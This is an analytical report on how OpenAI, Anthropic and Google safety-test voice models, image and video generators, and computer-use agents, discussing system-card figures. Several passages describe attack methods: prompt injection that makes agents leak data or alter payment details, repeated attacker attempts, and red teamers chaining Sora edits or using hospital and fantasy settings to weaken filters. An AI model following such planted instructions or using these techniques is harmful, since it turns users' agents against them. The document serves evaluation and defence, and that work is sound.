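| Gore | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

GPT-Live-1's improvement looks much larger on the synthetic prompts than on the real ones. Across the six categories that appear in both tables, the full-size model's average score rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on synthetic prompts but only from 0.89 to 0.93 on real ones. Most of the gain on real prompts came from the illicit behaviour category.

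It helped to have both tests for emotional reliance, because OpenAI would have reported a clear improvement if it had run only the synthetic one. The full-size model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real prompts, even though OpenAI had made emotional reliance a priority after early red teaming.

OpenAI says the fall was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it, but doesn't give the number of prompts. If the two models' results were independent, a fall of this size would be significant at the usual 5% level with about 270 prompts per model, so the test probably used fewer. With 100 prompts, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 4. The result is therefore weak evidence of a decline, but it gives little reassurance that there wasn't one.

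GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the older voice mode on the real prompts, even though OpenAI had selected cases that went badly for the older mode. The fall is a little more worrying because this selection, which didn't target the new model's worst cases, should have favoured the new model.

On real prompts, the smaller model, which free users get by default, scored 0.84 for mental health and 0.78 for emotional reliance. The default model for paying users scored 0.90 and 0.82. The prompts were difficult, so these scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

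Neither table includes over-refusals. OpenAI reported them for GPT-4o, but for GPT-Live readers can't tell whether the large gain on illicit behaviour came partly from refusing more legitimate questions. The scores also cover GPT-Live working with GPT-5.5, the stronger model behind it, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-5.5's better answers and have little to do with voice.

Neither the real recordings nor the synthetic prompts clearly test how GPT-Live responds to the sound of a real, upset person. OpenAI transcribed the recordings, which may have removed their tone and noise. The synthetic prompts reached the model as audio, but in a synthesiser's voice.

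### Three rounds of red teaming

Human testers could fill some of that gap. OpenAI began red teaming GPT-Live before the model had any safety training, to see how it behaved by default, and ran two more rounds as it added safeguards. Its internal and external testers worked in several languages, and their tests included voices that sounded like a child's, impersonation, scams and altered audio.

In the first round of testing, the model already complied with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI concentrated on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

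OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but it doesn't publish the failure rates from those rounds or the number of testers. The biggest omission is data on changes to the audio, such as noise and interruptions. In 2024 the company had only anecdotes about these, and two years later it still gave no score for them, although GPT-Live's main selling point is that people can talk over it.

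### Changes since the July card

OpenAI added a safeguard for tracing audio after GPT-Live's launch. An update to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that, since 31 July, supported recordings have carried a SynthID watermark, designed to be inaudible, and that the public can check files for it. In September, OpenAI opened the model to developers, with custom voices and support for telephone calls, as announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

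The July card doesn't cover either of the September features, custom voices and phone calls, though both matter in the case of the invoice fraudster. OpenAI's 2024 filter could prevent impersonation by blocking every voice outside a short approved list. With custom voices, someone also has to check whether a customer has the right to use a particular voice. Phone calls bring background noise and poor sound, and GPT-4o's safety behaviour had seemed weaker in those conditions.

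OpenAI has since released GPT-Live-1.1. It opened the model to developers on 19 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, so even a minor version of a voice model can get its own card.

### Had the converted tests missed weaknesses?

In 2024, GPT-4o's voice mode scored 0.93 or better on OpenAI's converted tests. In 2026, the older voice mode scored as low as 0.57 on the new synthetic prompts, and its mini version as low as 0.47. The lower scores may mean that reading text prompts aloud had hidden serious weaknesses, which OpenAI found once it wrote tests for voice.

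But OpenAI made the new synthetic prompts, which it calls "voice-native", by writing text and converting it to speech, much as it had for GPT-4o. The main difference was that the text was new and harder. The low scores therefore aren't evidence that speech synthesis is a bad way to test.

They also don't show how often the older voice mode failed in normal use, because OpenAI aimed the prompts at areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. Tests before launch generally use prompts chosen to be difficult across the industry, according to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*.

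The 0.57 is especially weak evidence because it comes from the mental-health category. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company created its mental-health and emotional-reliance tests in October 2025. That was more than a year after the GPT-4o card, so there were no such text tests to convert in 2024.

Topics that OpenAI tested both times give a fairer comparison. The 2024 figures come from the more favourable results in the GPT-4o appendix, which break the scores down by topic:

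| Topic | GPT-4o audio, 2024 | Older voice mode, real prompts, 2026 | Older voice mode, synthetic prompts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Self-harm | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Sexual content | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The 2024 and 2026 tests don't match exactly. The 2024 categories were narrower. For example, they covered instructions for self-harm rather than every unsafe reply about it. In 2026, OpenAI also used the latest version of the older voice mode, not the model it had tested in August 2024, and it may have changed its grading.

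Even so, the result for illicit behaviour is hard to dismiss. The older voice mode gave an unsafe reply to about a quarter of difficult requests from real users, whereas the converted tests had found almost no failures. The 2024 prompts were very probably too easy or too narrow to reveal this weakness.

It is much less clear whether the weakness was specific to voice. OpenAI didn't report how a text model did on the same new prompts, and text models had trouble with hard prompts too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model did worse on difficult mental-health conversations than either the October version or GPT-5.1 Instant. If the text model would also have failed a quarter of the illicit requests, the problem was in OpenAI's text tests and carried over to the voice tests.

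OpenAI could check whether tests converted from text miss failures that occur with real speech by giving one model the same requests as original recordings, as transcripts read by a synthesiser, and as text. If the model did worse on synthesised speech than on text, speech itself would be weakening its refusals. If it did even worse on the recordings, the cause would be tone, noise or interruptions, and only tests using real speech could find those failures. If it did equally well on all three, OpenAI could keep converting its text prompts to speech and spend the money on writing harder ones.

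## How have image and video generators been tested?

OpenAI's voice tests mostly scored the model's own replies. Image and video generators depend more on separate filters, which check the request before generation and the result afterwards. In a 2026 test, OpenAI's image generator produced harmful pictures for 22% of hard prompts. With its filters, harmful pictures would have reached the user for only 0.9% of the prompts. Testing the generator alone would have overstated the product's danger on those prompts by a factor of about 25.

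OpenAI tests its image and video generators as whole products, and has published results for several of them since December 2024. Its methods may not be typical of other developers.

### GPT-4o: three sets of prompts

OpenAI already had an image generator, DALL·E 3, when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI described the new system as significantly more capable. It could make photorealistic pictures, put readable text in them and transform pictures that users uploaded. These abilities created new risks, such as someone uploading a photograph of a colleague and asking for a humiliating version.

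OpenAI first explored the model's abilities internally, then used what it learned to choose topics for outside testers. The testers came from its own network of red teamers and from the company Scale AI, and they could use jailbreaks. To the automated tests it had built from their conversations and from synthetic ones, OpenAI added a third set of prompts that resembled real use. Some of the synthetic conversations included uploaded images. It ran each set with the filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals as well:

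| Prompts | Safeguards | Avoided harmful output | Avoided wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Human red teamers | Filters and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Synthetic | Filters and chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic | Filters and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

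The chat model's refusals were as poor a trade-off on the synthetic prompts as on the red teamers' prompts. They reduced harmful outputs only from 3.1% to 2.5%, while raising wrongful refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%.

OpenAI said similar results on human and synthetic prompts gave it more confidence in its policies. But it had generated the synthetic prompts from those policies and graded both sets against them. If the policies left out some kind of harmful picture, neither test would have counted it.

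The results for erotic images suggest that human testers were still useful. With every safeguard on, 2.1% of the 364 prompts from human testers produced a harmful output (about eight failures), compared with 0.8% of the 927 synthetic prompts (about seven).

Surprisingly, the realistic prompts had the worst safety score. With every safeguard on, 6.8% of them led to harmful output, compared with 2.9% of the red teamers' prompts. OpenAI doesn't explain this. It may have tuned its filters to stop the red teamers' tricks, so that plainly worded requests got through more often. The realistic set may also have contained more borderline cases. OpenAI drew these prompts from its safety categories, so the 6.8% rate presumably doesn't apply to ordinary image requests.

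The realistic prompts were also text only, so this test did not measure how the system handled uploaded photographs, even though editing them was one of its main new abilities.

Some problems don't show up in any single picture, so a filter that judges one picture at a time can't find them. One picture of a male doctor is fine, for example, but a system that nearly always draws doctors as men may be biased. OpenAI tested for this by running prompts such as "a doctor" 20 times each and counting who appeared. In pictures of individuals, 79% were male, down from 86% with DALL·E 3.

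### ChatGPT Images 2.0: what each filter caught

For ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI tested the filters separately. It wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and had the model generate a picture for each. It used an automated grader to flag the pictures that broke the rules, then checked whether the prompt filter or the image filter would have caught each one.

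It repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws. The figures for this mode include OpenAI's repeat runs:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image filter | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 | 222 |
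| Caught by at least one filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The image filter was stronger than the prompt filter, but it was well worth having both. In standard mode, the image filter missed 87 harmful pictures, and the prompt filter caught 60 of them. The other 27 got past both filters, compared with the roughly 20 expected if the filters' mistakes had been unrelated, so the filters mostly failed on different pictures.

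Thinking mode generated harmful pictures less than a third as often, but the filters missed a larger share of them, so harmful pictures that would have reached users made up almost the same share of all its pictures. OpenAI says it trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, but doesn't explain why the filters missed more. Probably the model had already dealt with the obvious requests, and the ones left were hard for the filters to recognise too.

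This is a strong reason to test the layers together. If OpenAI had measured the filters only in standard mode and assumed they would also catch 96.1% of harmful pictures in thinking mode, it would have predicted a final failure rate of about 0.3%, when the real rate was 0.8%.

A harmful picture that the grader failed to recognise would count as safe, so the true number of misses could be higher. In place of the missing over-refusal score, OpenAI could have reported how many of the 2,427 harmless pictures from standard mode the filters would have blocked.

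### ChatGPT Images 2.5 and 2.6

Five months later, OpenAI tested Sunburst and Flare, the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5. With the filters on, Sunburst showed a harmful picture for 1.09% of hard prompts and Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Images 2.0 had a failure rate of 0.9% in its own card, and nearly twice that when OpenAI tested it again. The newer prompts may have been harder, or OpenAI may have changed the grading or the filters. Readers can compare models within a card but not across cards, so it helped that OpenAI reran the old model.

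The results for Sunburst also varied a lot by subject:

| Policy area | Harmless picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Sexual content had one of the lowest failure rates, but only because the filters blocked almost nine in ten prompts, so a fault in those filters could do serious harm. A broken filter would matter less for political prompts, because the model usually drew something harmless anyway.

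Wrongdoing had the highest failure rate. It is also probably where the invoice fraudster's request would belong.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but readers can sometimes infer it from the percentages. Every percentage for extremism matches a whole number of prompts out of 39. If there were 39, the drop from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with Sunburst came from a single picture. The percentages for sexual content fit 193 prompts, which would mean harmful pictures fell from four to one.

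The worst omission is that OpenAI gives no separate score for convincing deepfakes, which it names as the main new risk of Images 2.5. It puts "compromising depictions of real people" in an "other" category, along with religious satire and attempted jailbreaks. Sunburst's failure rate for this whole category was 1.64%, and readers can't tell how much of that came from deepfakes.

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also mention no outside red teamers, apart from the bioweapons expert who checked some Images 2.0 pictures. OpenAI may have used others without saying so. If it didn't, it relied on fixed sets of prompts to test models that could do much more than the one it gave outside testers in 2025.

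OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and its safety site lists a separate system card covering the model's evaluations and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the model can make GIFs, which are short looping animations, so testers of an image generator now face some of the same problems as testers of video.

They also have to worry about failures too rare for a few thousand prompts to reveal. People were making more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's models in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and 4 billion by November. If one in a million of those 4 billion were harmful and got past the filters, that would be 4,000 a week.

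### Sora: outside testers and artists

Sora, OpenAI's first video generator, made silent clips of up to 20 seconds. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that outside red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also arranged tests of a version without the product's safeguards.

The red teamers found that requests set in a hospital or a fantasy world could weaken the safeguards against sexual content, and OpenAI then added protections. The red teamers also took the most worrying video they had made and used it as the starting point for another. By repeating this, they reached forbidden content that they couldn't get with a single prompt.

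Sora had tools to remix, blend and recut videos, and a harmless upload could become harmful after a few edits. OpenAI found gaps in its filters by letting testers use the actual product, and it strengthened the filters before launch. This is a good reason to test the product itself, since a test that grades one result from one prompt would have missed these gaps.

OpenAI also gathered evidence from more than 300 early users of Sora, mainly artists and film-makers, who made over 500,000 requests in nine months. But these users had different interests from the people a fake video might hurt. They found the visible watermark awkward for their work, and OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without it. The blind people who tried GPT-4V early were also the people most at risk from its mistakes, but nobody took part in Sora's pilot as a viewer who might be deceived or as a person shown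 in a video against their will.

The automated tests were fairly small. OpenAI used about 200 forbidden samples per category to test its filters for nudity and suggestive content. Checks on the request stopped 97.25% of the samples, and adding checks on the finished video raised this only to 97.59%. In a test of about 500 synthetic prompts, a filter for deceptive election videos caught 98.23% of harmful cases, but about 1 in 9 of the cases it flagged were acceptable (88.80% precision).

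### Sora 2: more scores, fewer details about the testing

Sora 2 added sound, more realistic motion and a social app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) has more results than the earlier card but says much less about the people who did the testing:

| | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | In nine countries | No number or location |
| Videos they tested | More than 15,000 | No number |
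| Automated tests | About 200 samples per category for nudity, about 500 for elections | "Thousands" of prompts in total |
| Harmless content blocked | Figures for two filters | A score in every category |
| Limits at launch | Adults only, few users could upload pictures of people | Access by invitation, no uploads of realistic people or of video |

OpenAI may well have tested Sora 2 more than Sora. Readers just can't tell, although the newer product could do more harm.

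To test Sora 2's filters, OpenAI ran prompts from red teaming through a "helpful-only" version of the model, meaning one that tries to fulfil every request. It graded the resulting videos and checked which ones the filters would block. This is an efficient way to collect harmful videos, and OpenAI can reuse them whenever it changes a filter. The scores were:

| Category | Harmful content blocked | Harmless content allowed |
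|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

OpenAI calls the middle column not_unsafe, the name it had used for GPT-4o's pictures, but the GPT-4o figure covered all the test prompts. For Sora 2, it is the filters' recall, which covers only the harmful videos. The two measures can differ considerably. On Images 2.0, for example, the filters' recall was 96.1%, while 99.1% of all prompts ended safely. Sora 2's 95.10% for violent videos therefore can't be compared directly with the 97.1% for GPT-4o's pictures.

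Self-harm had the best protection and the most wrongful blocking, which is the usual trade-off. For sexual content, the filters blocked fewer harmless videos when a real person was involved. This is unexpected, because OpenAI applies extra safeguards to videos of real people, which should block more harmless videos as well as more harmful ones. The two sets of prompts probably differed in difficulty, so the results don't show how much the extra safeguards helped.

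### What motion and sound add to the work

A video takes much longer to judge than a picture. Watching Sora's 15,000 test videos once would take 83 hours if each ran for the maximum 20 seconds.

Filters save time by scanning only some of a video's frames. OpenAI's child-safety filters scanned two frames of each second of Sora's output, and its election-content check scanned one. In a 20-second video at 30 frames a second, the child-safety filters would scan 40 of the 600 frames. They could miss a forbidden image that appeared for a quarter of a second between scanned frames. Testers can check for this by inserting harmful images at random points in otherwise harmless videos, for different lengths of time, but OpenAI published no such test.

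Even a filter that checked every frame could misclassify the video if it checked each one separately, because a single frame may not show whether someone is helping a child up or pushing the child down.

Sound is even harder to check. OpenAI checked Sora 2's speech by scanning transcripts, which contain the words but not the voice. Suppose the invoice fraudster makes a video in which the clerk's manager says, "Please pay the attached invoice today." Every frame looks ordinary and the transcript is harmless. The video is harmful because the manager never said it, and a filter would need to recognise the manager's face or voice to flag it. OpenAI reports no score for sound in the Sora 2 card, so readers can't tell how often the system imitated a real voice.

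OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) acknowledges that sound "raises the bar for safety" and that perfect protection is difficult. The company set stricter rules for video than for pictures because video adds realism, motion and sound. It also blocked attempts to make music that imitated living artists.

Sora takes several seconds to generate a video, so OpenAI could run slower, more precise checks on prompts and uploads during that time without making users wait longer.

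### Pictures and videos of real people

Filters can often recognise a famous face, but they can't detect whether someone agreed to appear. OpenAI has therefore relied heavily on product rules to prevent misuse of people's likenesses, and has changed those rules several times.

With DALL·E, OpenAI tried to prevent all pictures of public figures. It allowed GPT-4o to draw adult public figures, partly for satire and education, unless they opted out. It was stricter with video, launching Sora 2 with a ban on real people's likenesses, except those of users who had consented through a feature called cameo.

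A ban like this makes testing simpler, because any output showing a recognisable person who hasn't used cameo is a failure. When a system allows some pictures of real people, testers must also decide which ones are abusive. A cartoon of a president falling over might be fair satire, while the same cartoon of a schoolteacher could be bullying.

By March 2026, OpenAI was letting Sora users upload photographs of friends and family if they stated that everyone shown had consented. Users could lie about this, so the important thing to test was what Sora would make from a photograph of someone who had not consented. OpenAI said that videos made from uploaded photographs had even stricter safeguards than cameo videos, but its announcement gave no test results. The company closed Sora on 26 April.

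The Sora 2 card covers sexual misuse of a person's likeness, and the filters blocked 98.40% of harmful videos in that category. But OpenAI gave no score for impersonation or fraud. The 2024 Sora card describes a filter for harmful deepfakes but doesn't include how often it worked.

### Child safety

Testers can't simply ask a generator for sexual images of children and count how often it complies, because the images could be illegal. Runway, which makes video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible". OpenAI also says its red teaming in this area followed legal restrictions.

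Legal limits on holding child sexual abuse images also affect how developers build filters to detect them. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two approaches. Some developers train a filter on real abuse images, which usually requires working with an organisation that can lawfully hold them. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids the illegal material but can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit.

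OpenAI uses several layers. It compares uploads with known abuse images, and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to look for new ones. It also built its own filter to recognise children in uploaded pictures. OpenAI tested Sora's version on 4,974 images. The filter was supposed to flag realistic children and ignore everyone else, including cartoon children:

| Images | Number | Flagged as a child |
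|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 |
| Fictional children | 1,050 | 323 |
| Fictional adults | 965 | 7 |

The filter missed 34 realistic children, or about 2%. It also made 366 wrong flags, 323 of them for cartoons and other fictional children. It rarely mistook a real adult for a child.

OpenAI based GPT-4o's filter on Sora's, and its recall and precision were each within about a point of Sora's. But it failed to recognise about 22% of realistic adults as adults. It recognised 99% of realistic people as realistic, so it must have labelled nearly all of these adults as children. The filter would therefore have stopped about a fifth of the adults in the test from editing their own photographs.

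The test may have included many young-looking adults, and OpenAI reasonably treats doubtful cases as children when the alternative is to let someone edit a child's photograph. But the false positives affected very different groups, which the two precision scores don't show. With Sora, they mainly affected people who wanted to animate cartoons, and with GPT-4o, they mainly affected adults who looked young.

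These tests measure whether a filter can recognise a child, not how often the whole product would block a sexual image of one. OpenAI says it ran several additional sets of tests on the most serious risks to minors for both Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, but neither card includes the results. The company has good reason to keep the prompts secret, since they could help an abuser, but its reason for not publishing the number of tests and the failure rate is less clear.

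In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate card for a classifier that detects sexual abuse images of children. It covers tests on stored images and in live use, trials with partners, and performance across demographic groups. The demographic tests are especially welcome because OpenAI had warned in 2024 that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups. A filter with that bias would wrongly block adults from those groups more often than other adults, and an overall precision score wouldn't show it.

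## How has testing been scoped for models that use tools?

The harm from a model's click depends on what the click does, so reviewers can't judge it just by looking, as they usually can with a generated picture. Clicking "Send" might deliver a birthday greeting or the company's payroll file. Testers have to check what the click changed and whether the user wanted that change.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 50 actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, about 5% of its tasks will include at least one.

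Developers test for three main problems: users who ask for harmful tasks, serious mistakes by the agent, and prompt injection. In the invoice case, the fraudster could tell an agent to send fake invoices, the accounts clerk's agent could pay the wrong company by accident, or instructions in an email could make the clerk's agent change a supplier's bank details. OpenAI grouped the new risks of ChatGPT agent this way, and Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* lists almost the same three.

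### ChatGPT agent: old tests and new ones

OpenAI made ChatGPT agent in July 2025 by combining deep research, which searched the web and wrote reports, with Operator, which clicked through websites in a remote browser. OpenAI also added a command line and connections to outside services such as Google Drive.

The company first reran some of its chat tests, including those for forbidden content, jailbreaks and bias. It also wrote new tests for image input. The agent mostly did about as well as, or slightly better than, o3, an earlier model from the same family.

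But tools had changed what some of the old tests measured. On a set of 4,000 factual questions, the agent answered 91.4% correctly, compared with 95.4% for o3 with web browsing. OpenAI found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading. Browsing can also inflate a score, because the agent may find a test's answers online instead of working them out. A developer that adds a browser may have to fix old tests as well as write new ones.

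OpenAI's main new tests gave these results, where higher is safer:

| Risk | What the agent should do | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refuse tasks that invade privacy | 98.5% | Not given |
| Harmful request | Refuse forbidden financial tasks, such as gambling | 97.0% | Not given |
| Harmful request | Refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% | 98% |
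| Mistake | Ask the user before a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Prompt injection | Ignore planted instructions (text browser, synthetic cases) | 99.5% | Not given |
| Prompt injection | Ignore planted instructions (visual browser, cases from red teaming) | 95% | 89% |
| Prompt injection | Protect data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt injection | Protect data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 75% |

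ChatGPT agent did worse than Operator with o3 on four of the five tests that have both scores, although it had more tools it could do damage with. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so chance may explain the smaller differences. Chance is less likely to explain the difference on high-stakes financial tasks, where Operator scored 98% and ChatGPT agent scored 89%.

The agent's worst result was failing a third of the tests in which an attacker tried to make it fetch and give away private data. These tests covered the model alone. The product also had automated monitors, confirmations and limits on network access, but OpenAI published no prompt-injection score for the model and these protections together, so readers had to trust that the protections made up for the model's failures.

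The planted-instruction tests also suggest that using human testers was worthwhile. The agent failed 0.5% of the synthetic cases and 5% of those based on red teaming. The two sets used different browsers, so the testers' skill doesn't account for all of the tenfold gap.

Several cybersecurity organisations helped OpenAI red-team for prompt injection. Human red teamers otherwise covered only biological risk, so OpenAI seems to have relied on its own tests for serious mistakes and most harmful requests. It withheld details of the security firms' findings to avoid helping attackers. That justifies keeping the attacks secret, but OpenAI could still have published how many succeeded and how many still worked after its fixes.

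### What a confirmation score measures

OpenAI measured recall, the share of relevant actions for which the agent first asked the user to confirm. Overall recall was 91.0%, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. Recall was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and changes to who could open a document, and 99.9% for sending high-stakes messages.

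There is no matching figure for how often the agent asks unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall, but its users would soon start approving requests without reading them. Reporting recall alone has the same problem as reporting a safety score without an over-refusal score.

The tests also don't show whether users catch the mistakes. Suppose the clerk's agent asks whether to pay a fraudulent $200,000 invoice, and the clerk says yes because the invoice looks genuine. The agent passes the test because it asked, even though the fraudster gets the money. To measure how well confirmations protect users, OpenAI would need to have people use the agent for ordinary work, mix in a few bad payments, and count how many the users stop.

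OpenAI also had a "watch mode", which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email or banking if the user became inactive or left the conversation, but this did not ensure that the user was paying attention.

Some of the checks were very small. OpenAI tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. An agent that leaked data a quarter of the time would still have about a 10% chance of passing all eight.

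### Anthropic: measuring repeated attacks

Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer in a public beta in October 2024. The model looked at screenshots, moved a cursor and typed. The US and British AI safety institutes tested it before release, and Anthropic warned developers that instructions on a web page could override the user's.

Anthropic has since published much more detailed results on prompt injection. When it launched a new version of its browser extension in late 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards barely helped this model, which readers could see only because Anthropic published all three figures.

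A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some situations were fairly resistant while others were easy to exploit, so a single average can hide the weak ones.

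Attack success rates can also differ between tools, so testing only one tool can miss a weakness in another. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, where the model works through windows and buttons, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

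Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, has separate tests for coding, computer use and browsing. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1:

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
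| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

Gray Swan supplied the automated attackers for coding and computer use, and Anthropic built the browser test. The coding results depended heavily on the attacker. A better one raised the attack success rate about sixfold against the same model, Fable 5.1, in the same 40 scenarios, both with and without the extra safeguards.

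The success rate also depends on whether Anthropic counts attempts or scenarios. With safeguards on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, or 90%. The rate per attempt is more useful for judging the risk from a single malicious web page, and the rate per scenario is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive to the attacker, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios and gave it far more attempts than a real attacker could probably make unnoticed.

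In the computer-use tests, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. That result looks reassuring for the 14 scenarios tested, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of computer work.

Gray Swan also ran a benchmark it had created with the British and American government institutes and several developers. It includes 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen from attacks people devised in public competitions. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and 4.1% of cases involving graphical computer use.

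This benchmark changes as attackers improve. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In the September card, after Gray Swan updated the benchmark, the rate was 4.8%. A model's score can therefore get worse even if the model hasn't changed, but a fixed test would have missed the newer attacks.

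The Decoder's title refers to another result for Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with the model's protections on. That is impressive, but OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection, and the stronger coding attacker's success against Opus 5 supports that caution.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Anthropic found a problem with how its safeguards interact. One filter passes requests related to hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this filter redirected about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

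The comparison isn't quite fair, because the filter determined which requests each model received. The two models also did about equally well on Gray Swan's benchmark. Still, a filter meant to prevent misuse by the user probably made the coding agent easier for outsiders to hijack. Anthropic could find this only by testing the model and its filters together. It said it was working to improve how its filters interact.

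A default setting can affect test results. Gray Swan found that some tests labelled in earlier Anthropic cards as running without extended reasoning had allowed it. A change in the software's default behaviour had turned it on. Anthropic corrected the figures in the September card.

### Harmful requests to Claude

Anthropic tests requests from malicious users separately. For coding, it uses 61 forbidden requests and 61 that are allowed but sensitive, such as checking a website for security weaknesses. It runs each request ten times. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, refused 90.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.4% of the allowed ones.

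Anthropic tests computer use with 112 harmful tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them, all but 16, and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Anthropic reported no matching score for harmless computer tasks, so it is hard to tell whether Opus 5 was better at recognising harm or more likely to refuse any task.

These tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, so they don't measure how often a fraudster using the finished product would succeed.

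Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 card, published three weeks later, reports that the model resisted prompt injection by outside attackers about as well as Opus 5 or better, but refused malicious agent requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Combining these results into a single "agent safety" score would have hidden the drop in refusals.

Anthropic looks for careless actions in an audit of the model's general behaviour. This audit is separate from its agent tests, which have no counterpart to OpenAI's confirmation scores. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the audit found Claude Opus 5.5 much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

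### Google: safety tests from the parent model

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) covers a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google trained further to operate web pages. It relies on the safety evaluations already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also mentions human red teaming by specialist teams and other evaluations during the new model's development, but gives no refusal, confirmation or prompt-injection rates.

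This is a weak use of inheritance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chat results may well indicate whether the new model will write hateful text, but they don't measure how often it will click the wrong button or follow malicious instructions on a web page. Google lists both of these failures as risks of the new model.

Google published scores on several tests of how well the model completed tasks, and a company called Browserbase measured some of them independently. But the card names no outside safety tester.

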